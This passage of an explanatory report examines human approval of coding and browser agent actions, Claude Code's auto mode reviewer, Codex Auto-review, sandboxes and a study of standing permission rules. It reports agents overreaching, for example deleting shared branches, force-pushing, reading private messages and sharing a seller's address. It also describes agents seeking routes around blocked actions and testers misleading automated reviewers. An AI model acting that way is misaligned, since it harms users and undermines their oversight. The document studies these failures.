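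The test setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. Some may have noticed the command but approved it because they assumed that damage to a test environment wouldn't matter. The study counts them as having missed the danger, although they might have refused the same command at work. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and a dangerous command unrelated to the task should be easier to notice than an agent's plausible mistake.

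The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic did not report assigning the number of earlier prompts at random. Testers who click quickly will see more prompts in an hour than those who stop to read. If the group with 50 or more prompts had more quick clickers, its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had changed during the session.

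The commands shown late in a session were probably not harder to recognise, since the automatic reviewer's block rate stayed flat. To test the other explanations, an experimenter could randomly assign the dangerous command to be the fifth or fifty-fifth prompt before each session, then keep every tester in the session long enough to see it.

The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, but judging requests was their whole task and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one bad request among many good ones, which is closer to how people use a coding agent. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much each of these differences contributed, but together they make it doubtful that ordinary users catch most of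 the dangerous commands they see.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, without Anthropic's involvement. Nearly 80% of respondents used Claude Code, often along with other agents. The researchers asked how carefully respondents reviewed agent-written code, and how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review.

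Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference well within the range of chance. A developer who reads every line the agent writes may therefore still approve the commands it runs without checking them. Those commands can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting a database or sending a password to another machine.

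The 61% includes anyone who is lax about even one of the seven types. The shares for individual types were lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues also accept that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. Their survey relied on people's memory of their habits and did not test whether anyone let a harmful action through.

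One habit did go with more careful approval. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often waved through four types of action:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- using personal, customer or otherwise protected data
- changing the configuration of databases, deployment or production systems
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That would fit the cockpit studies, in which pilots did worst when they had to work out the side effects of a change themselves. But the survey cannot show that diffs cause the extra care, because people who like to see exactly what changed may be more careful about everything. Also, only six of the 76 links tested between review habits and approval habits were statistically significant.

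Developers who knew about the risks tended to review actions less closely. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and see more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more than other developers did.

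Developers who gave their agents more freedom also didn't compensate by checking them more closely. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy in a kind of work was associated with more frequent approval without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents had done, so most had no routine way to find a bad approval afterwards.

### Habit and deadlines

*Let the Agent Do It?* comes closer to explaining how people come to approve prompts without reading them. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

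Slightly under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, about a quarter focus on the command or the title, and a fifth approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people find it hard to notice their own habits. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Another thought the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

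Deadlines also lead people who know better to skip reviewing the agent's work. A practitioner with three hours left to deliver described letting the agent generate the code, then testing and shipping it without reading anything. Testing will show whether the program works, but not whether the agent copied a password along the way. In Claude Code, a developer who chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command to get through a busy afternoon creates a rule that still applies in that project months later.

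Over three-quarters of respondents said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of ordinary coding work should be both risky and unexpected, yet only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused it. The respondents and the testers were different people, and some respondents may have overstated their care. But both results can also be true, because people who have stopped reading the prompts will not notice that a request is a deletion and so will not check it more carefully.

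### Approving more, interrupting more

A developer can supervise an agent by approving each prompt, or by letting it run, watching what it does and pressing a key to stop it. Experienced users make more use of the second approach, according to Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (everything the agent does between one user message and the next) that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

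Anthropic interprets the gradual change as growing trust. Its report, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, cautions that some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit their preference for a more independent agent, since the default settings required approval for each action. Long-term users are also self-selected, because people who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have quit well before their 750th session.

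*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of logs from real coding sessions, found similar levels of interruption. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. More often, users waited until the agent had finished and then told it what to correct.

Interruption works well when a mistake unfolds slowly, but badly when an action is quick or can't be undone. If an agent starts a ten-minute rewrite of the wrong module, an attentive developer can stop it after two minutes. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read the folder's name, and a correction sent after the agent's turn can't unsend an email.

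More people report stepping in for the slower kind of problem than for a risky command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, 51% because it was changing more than they had asked, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

Refusals at the prompt may be mostly of this kind too. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and users catch 13.6% of them, as the testers did, they stop only one or two dangerous actions. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 of the 1,000 requests, so the other 28 or 29 refusals would concern safe actions that the user did not want, or wanted done differently. Experienced users who switch off the prompts and watch the agent instead can still do most of that steering. They give up the chance to stop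 a dangerous command before it runs, but if they performed like the testers, they seldom used it.

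## Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check in place of the prompt

Developers who switch off Claude Code's prompts can still interrupt the agent, but almost nothing checks a command before it runs. In auto mode, a second model checks commands first. It allows routine actions without asking the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. Claude Code asks the user to decide only when the second model repeatedly blocks actions.

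### The case for asking less

The argument for auto mode starts from Anthropic's test, in which the automatic reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. A prompt that people answer without reading takes up their time and gives them very little protection.

Frequent prompts also push people towards having no check at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this among OpenAI staff who use Codex. A sizable minority had let it run any command that begins with "python" without approval. One settings file always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with safeguards switched off.

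When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any standing rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as `python *`, and sends the commands it covers to the reviewer. Narrow rules stay in force. A developer with a blanket Python rule therefore gets more checking in auto mode than in Manual mode, where the rule lets every Python command through.

The remaining prompts may also be more informative. Auto mode falls back to asking the user only after the reviewer has rejected several actions, so a prompt, like a browser's malware warning, is a sign that something may be wrong.

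Auto mode also saves time, because an agent that doesn't stop for routine approvals can work for hours on a large task. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. But keen users may have adopted it first, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

### From research preview to default

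Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the last week of March 2026. It presented the mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a middle path between constant prompts and none, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. In May, Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan for individuals.

On 7 August the company announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that day that the change had taken effect. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds still had to opt in.

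That exception lasted less than two months. By early October, Anthropic had released a version that starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider, in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations that apply Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Runs launched by a script also start in Manual mode unless the script chooses another mode.

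On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Its published evidence covers only Claude Code. The results may not carry over to other uses, because a coding agent's edits usually leave a record that lets the developer inspect and undo them, and some other tasks do not.

### The path of an action

Claude Code runs each action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that determines the outcome. The order below follows Anthropic's documentation but omits some special cases.

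1. The user's standing rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt.
2. Claude Code then allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. Developers normally keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can review these edits afterwards. A few protected files are an exception.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer. This includes most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

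The reviewer works in two stages, as Anthropic described in March. The first is a fast filter that gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning about it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower and more expensive second stage is seldom needed.

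The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Some useful context is lost as a result. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

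When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer, but it can also look for another way to get the same result. For a time, Claude Code told the agent that a refusal covered the outcome as well as the exact command. Anthropic removed that wording on 7 October and gave no reason in its release notes.

When auto mode blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. Since 30 October, Claude Code has refused such an approval when the action is too long for the user to read in full. This guards against one kind of uninformed approval, but users can still approve shorter actions without reading them.

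After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses and the confirmation prompts return. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer the prompts. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit, but it now skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

### "Clean up old branches"

One case Anthropic designed the reviewer to stop came from its own incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project, stored on the developer's own machine (a local branch) or on a server shared with colleagues (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

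The agent was trying to help, and each step follows from the one before, but the user had asked only for a clean-up. The agent had inferred that this included the shared server, that its pattern identified the right branches and that nobody still needed them.

The reviewer first determines that the command would delete shared work and that the deletion may be irreversible. It then checks its list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user's request was vague and may have referred only to local branches, so the reviewer blocks the deletion.

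To get past the block, the user has to name both the action and its targets, as in "Delete the remote branches `login-test` and `old-menu`." "You can delete branches" is not enough because it doesn't specify which ones. Under the current rules, the approval normally covers only that one action, and a later deletion needs a new one.

Other agents make the same kind of inference. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a tidy-up request led three of four coding agents to delete an old settings file the user hadn't asked them to remove. When the study ran the same scenarios with and without a declaration of consent, Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised 17.1% of the time without the declaration and never with it. Real requests seldom list what is off limits, so an agent that respects explicit limits can still do damage when it has to guess them.

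### Why the reviewer misses things

Anthropic tested the reviewer in March on three sets of actions. The ordinary actions and the 52 cases of overreach (actions beyond what the user had asked for) came from its employees' use of Claude Code. The researchers generated the third set artificially.

| Actions | Number | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
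| Real overreach | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look reduces the share of ordinary actions that the reviewer wrongly stops from about one in 12 to about one in 250, which makes auto mode bearable to use. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped, and these account for more than half of the overreaching actions that get through.

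In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the code's shared history. The reviewer treats the request as permission and allows the force-push. It can make the same mistake when the user approved a similar action earlier.

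The reviewer can see from a command that it force-pushes, but it has to infer whether the user meant to permit that from a few words the user may have typed without thinking of force-pushing. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest actions that should have been blocked, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested. The user's messages help the reviewer recognise real requests, but it can also misread them. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

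The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and compare designs, so the reviewer could do worse on new ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The agent gets around most of these by finding another route, without prompting the user. But a user whose last few prompts were false alarms has the same reason to click "yes" as a browser user who keeps seeing harmless certificate errors.

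### Harm in flagged sessions

For its August announcement, Anthropic looked for harm in real sessions from May and June. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

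Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested. This is the most direct evidence that auto mode prevents damage, because it comes from real projects.

The comparison is still weak evidence about cause because Anthropic did not assign people to a mode at random. In May and June auto mode was optional, and those who chose it may have been more experienced or given the agent different work. Auto mode also supported only newer models, so some manual sessions may have used older models that made more mistakes.

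The way the safety system selected sessions could produce a gap even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Selection could also make auto mode look less safe than it is if people saved it for longer tasks, in which more can go wrong. Anthropic published neither the total number of sessions nor how often the system flagged sessions in each mode.

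The grading is also uncertain because the model had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for an action, and misjudging consent is the most common error of Anthropic's own reviewer. Randomly assigning users to a mode and having people check a sample of the grades would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Anthropic also had outside firms attack auto mode deliberately, and it strengthened the reviewer after they found weaknesses.

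### What the user gives up

A person who approves prompts without much thought still sees each command before it runs, and occasionally stops one because it isn't what they wanted. The automatic reviewer doesn't replace these refusals, because it checks whether an action is dangerous and whether it is authorised, and rewriting the wrong module may be neither dangerous nor plainly forbidden. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the user has fewer chances to see where the work is heading and may discover a mistake only in the finished result.

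Users can keep some of this control. For example, they can set a standing rule that forces a prompt before every `git push`. They can also write "don't push" in the conversation, and the reviewer will block pushes until they lift the restriction. But the reviewer finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose one when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a rule that forbids the action.

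Auto mode also shifts responsibility. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had moved all his work to auto mode in June and accepted that any mistake would be his own. He objects that a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it". Claude Code does show a notice the first time the default puts someone in auto mode, but a newcomer who has never used the prompts may not realise what the prompts did. However, clicking "yes" without thinking is also a weak basis for holding someone responsible.

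Developers who carefully read each command have the most to lose from auto mode. The testers' low catch rate is weak evidence of how much these developers would catch, and Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. Those who know they want the prompts can return to Manual mode with a keystroke, so the default takes nothing away from them. It may be worse for people who would have become careful reviewers but now never start.

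Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In August it advised people to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its documentation also warns against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations. A company that follows this advice has to decide in advance which work is sensitive, but the agent may reach a production system during a task that looked routine.

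### Sandboxes and Codex Auto-review

Another way to reduce prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what its actions can reach. A sandbox might let the agent edit one folder but block its access to the internet and the rest of the computer. The agent can then run commands without asking, because a bad one can damage only what is inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with an automatic reviewer. By default, Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but it must ask for approval before it crosses those limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a separate agent decide whether to approve these requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but not the limits.

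Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. About 93% of them (9,280) stayed within the sandbox and needed no review by a model or a person. The other 720 would have interrupted a person in the manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

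Approval rates are a poor measure of review quality, both for auto-review (about 99%) and for users (97%). Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, compared with the 83% implied by Anthropic's March test. These results don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic used real cases, and artificial ones may make the danger or the lack of consent more obvious.

Unlike a model that interprets consent, a sandbox is guaranteed to enforce its limits however persuasive or confused the agent is. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so the agent can still ruin project files it has permission to edit.

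Sandboxes often block useful work. Anthropic notes that each new capability must be configured and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. Users can combine Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands with auto mode. Auto mode's reviewer then judges which websites a command may contact, and the sandbox allows access to those sites for that command only.

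## An experiment comparing three ways to give permission

A person can approve every action an agent proposes, leave most approvals to a model, or set standing rules in advance. Anthropic, which had a product to promote, compared the first two among people doing coding work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three among people from outside the software industry, without funding from a company or institution. It examines what people gain and lose when they set rules instead of deciding case by case.

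### A day with an assistant

In August 2026, participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. It sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport or replying to a dinner host, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with the budget.

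Yan analysed the results of 113 people, each of whom used one of three arrangements:

- Per-action approval (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automatic review (44 people): a model had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Standing rules (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action. These were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

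All three groups saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic reviewer in this experiment could not block anything. If it had blocked the ten actions it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with the airport ride and two harmless deletions. The experiment therefore shows how people answer a filtered set of prompts, but provides little evidence of how well a model protects them when it can block actions.

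### Fewer prompts, more overreach

| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | 97.1% at most |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The figure for required actions under standing rules is an upper limit. "Never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions, and participants could refuse others when prompted. Yan describes completion as high in all three groups.

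After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person over the day. The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Yan preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, predicting that standing rules would save time overall and would fit people's earlier preferences better than automatic review. The results supported neither prediction. Participants with rules answered about seven fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but writing the rules took about half a minute, and the remaining time saving was within the margin of uncertainty. People who kept the same rules for a second day would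 not have to write them again, so the savings could grow with use.

The groups were small and not fully randomized. The software first assigned people at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was much smaller than the others. Those late recruits make up 19 of its 35 members and may have differed from the rest. They did not create the gap, since among the 94 people originally assigned at random, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval. Only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

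### How "ask" postpones the decision

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, so they had to approve each action individually, except the five harmless ones.

Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, after these "ask" rules prompted them to decide. Each of the 35 participants faced seven overreach actions, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. Unlike the developers who exempted whole programming languages from review, these participants gave little permission in advance.

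The rule-writers' answers before the simulated day help explain why they chose "ask" so often. Everyone judged two examples in each category, and rule-writers gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases. They chose an "ask" rule in 53 of those cases. That is reasonable, since one rule for spending has to cover both a ride the user needs and a lounge pass the user never mentioned. But some people avoided a firm rule even when their answers agreed. In 22 cases they had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, and they chose the matching rule in only half of them.

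Participants had some reason to avoid "never" rules. They wrote only six outside the private-data category, and by the study's counts these blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. A ban on sending information blocks a public post about the trip, but also the reply to the dinner host and the message to a roommate.

This does not explain the choices about private data. None of the required actions used private data, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Yan points out that they were setting a general rule without knowing which cases it would cover, so keeping the choice open may have seemed sensible. The paper warns that "ask" can look like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never", even though it leaves the decision unmade.

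### The airport call and the private messages

The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. Under per-action approval, 30 of 34 people allowed the call, as did 37 of 44 under automatic review. Of the 35 rule-writers, 31 had chosen "ask" for sending information, and all of them said yes. The study's totals imply that two of the other four had "allow" rules, which let the call go ahead, and two had "never" rules, which blocked it.

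Many of these people may have wanted the call. The study counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it, so a low blocking rate is partly due to approvals that nobody would regret. But this action doesn't explain the difference between the designs. Without it, the share of overreach blocked rises to about 68% with per-action approval, 60% with automatic review and 45% with standing rules.

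It is harder to argue that people welcomed the assistant reading their private messages. With per-action approval, 12 of 34 people (35%) allowed it, and under automatic review 19 of 44 (43%) did. Of the 35 rule-writers, ten had banned access to private data, so the assistant could not read their messages and never asked. Two had allowed it in advance, and 17 of the 23 who were prompted said yes. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 rule-writers (54%), a larger share than in either other group, even though ten had banned it.

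### Why people who wrote rules approved more

The same pattern appeared for every overreach action. The table shows the share of prompts that people approved. The last column includes only people whose "ask" rule produced a prompt.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
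| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan did not collect people's reasons, and the experiment cannot establish why the rates differ. However, the figures make some explanations less likely than others.

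Part of the difference may come from who received the prompts. People with the strongest objections could write "never" and not be counted, leaving those more inclined to agree. This effect is too small to explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 31 actions that their "never" rules blocked, they would have approved 133 of 230, or 58%, still far above the 40% approval rate among people who decided on each action individually.

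Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the session was short and rule-writers answered fewer prompts than the per-action group. Rule-writers also don't appear to have rushed, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the per-action group.

The prompts may also have meant different things to participants. The instructions for automatic review said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each prompt suggested a possible problem. Prompts from an "ask" rule don't suggest this, but neither do prompts that appear before every action, and the people who saw those refused the most.

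Writing the rules may itself have made people feel protected. Inside Retail's *Will privacy concerns hold back the rise of agentic commerce?* describes a 2013 finding from Carnegie Mellon University that people disclosed more sensitive information when they had more control over its publication. Similarly, someone who has just written "ask me first" might take the prompt as a sign that the safeguard is working and examine the request less closely. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it.

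People also changed their minds when a general question became a specific request. Rule-writers received prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched an example to which the same person had earlier answered "never". They approved 24 of these, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. Someone who dislikes the idea of unrequested purchases may find $12 insurance reasonable on the day of a flight. But the other two groups faced the same specific requests, so this alone does not explain why rule-writers approved more.

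An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by having half the participants write rules and then showing everyone the same prompts. If the rule-writers still approved more of them, the reason could not be which prompts they saw or how many.

### Feeling in control

After the simulated day, participants rated how much in control they felt, how hard the process was, how unsure they were, how well they understood their decisions and whether they would use the interface with a real assistant. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and none of the five ratings differed reliably between the rule-writers and either other group. With so few participants, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but the rule-writers showed no sign of feeling less in control, even though their assistant took more actions that the task didn't require.

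In one sense they were right, since they had personally approved most of the unrequested actions and the assistant followed their rules exactly. But people feel in control because they can decide, even when their decisions don't protect them. A company that tested these designs by asking users how they felt would find nothing wrong with standing rules, and might prefer them to per-action approval because they produce fewer prompts.

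### From a simulated day to real use

Like Anthropic's testers, the participants had nothing of their own at stake, so some may have approved actions they would refuse in real life. But the instructions told them to supervise the assistant as they would a new one, and the whole study took them about 11 minutes. Few people would pay such steady attention to an assistant they use every day.

Overreach was also far more common than in ordinary use, at seven of 18 actions. If people are less watchful when overreach is rare, designs that depend on their answers would block less of it in ordinary use than they did here. A "never" rule would remain just as effective over many requests, but a single session cannot show that advantage.

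Permission rules would be less reliable in a real product than in the experiment. The researcher had checked the category of every action, but a product would need software to work out whether an unfamiliar tool spends money or deletes something. Yan built a prototype in which a language model does this from the tool's name, description and list of inputs. On 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, its labels exactly matched those of human reviewers 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules across 120 tools, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11%, but the user could still approve an action the rule was meant to block.

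### Rules that decide more in advance

An "allow" rule does settle the decision, which can be worse. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* reports that Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale without his knowledge and gave the buyer his home address, and the buyer arrived at his house late at night. Meta told Robb that the sharing resulted from permissions he had granted when he first connected the agent to his Marketplace profile. A seller might want an agent to share an address for an agreed pickup, but only once the seller knows that someone is coming.

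Narrower rules could make it less risky to decide in advance. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase can limit the size of each trade an agent makes and the total it trades in 24 hours. They can also set trading to stop after a chosen percentage loss. The limits run on Coinbase's servers, where the agent cannot change them. A trade within the limits may still be one the user did not want. In Yan's simulated day, a price limit would not have separated wanted purchases from unwanted ones, because the insurance and the lounge pass both cost less than the ride. A rule about the purpose of the payment could have separated them, but a model would have to judge the purpose.

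Few people could write detailed rules from scratch, and commercial agents offer little help. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found in mid-2026 that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, with no apparent way to grant it in advance. By contrast, one research system lets users write a rule as code, but that would not help most of the people in this experiment.

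Yan suggests building rules from a person's answers. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the agent could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) goes further and has a model predict the person's decisions. In its study of 205 people, the predictions were 66.9% accurate without a person's past choices, and a history of one to four queries improved that by 10.8%. About 95% of participants granted automatic sharing at least once, according to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*. They were deciding about particular pieces of data, which may be easier than committing to a rule for all private data.

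A model trained on people's answers would also learn from approvals they gave without much thought. If it were trained on the answers of the rule-writers in Yan's experiment, its data would include approvals for two of every three overreach actions they were asked about. Requiring users to confirm a proposed rule gives them one more chance to notice the pattern, if they read the rule.

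## Browser agents and the confirmation of consequential actions

The people in Yan's experiment chose which kinds of action needed their permission. Companies that make browser agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing, make most of that choice for their users. The agent searches, reads and fills in forms freely, but stops before a consequential action such as a purchase, a message, a deletion or a login. A hotel booking might take 60 clicks, and the user might approve one or two of them. This spares people most of the repeated approvals that tire users of coding agents, but it works only if the agent stops in the right places.

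### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

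OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It trained Operator to ask for confirmation before many of the risky ones. For example, Operator would select the emails the user wanted to delete, then ask whether to proceed. It refused some tasks, such as buying stocks.

Operator handed control to the user when passwords or payment details had to be entered in the browser, and it took no screenshots while the user typed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. This keeps the information from the model and makes the user carry out the step. People may also notice more when they enter information themselves, as the cockpit studies suggested.

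On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also required the user to watch, and it paused if they became inactive or left the page. Watching is the most demanding of these arrangements because the user has to look for any mistake at any moment, without a question to direct their attention. The software can detect that someone has left but not that they have stopped paying attention.

ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, kept all these safeguards. Once it had logged in to an email or bank account, the user had to watch it for the rest of the task. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*).

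### The rules in 2026

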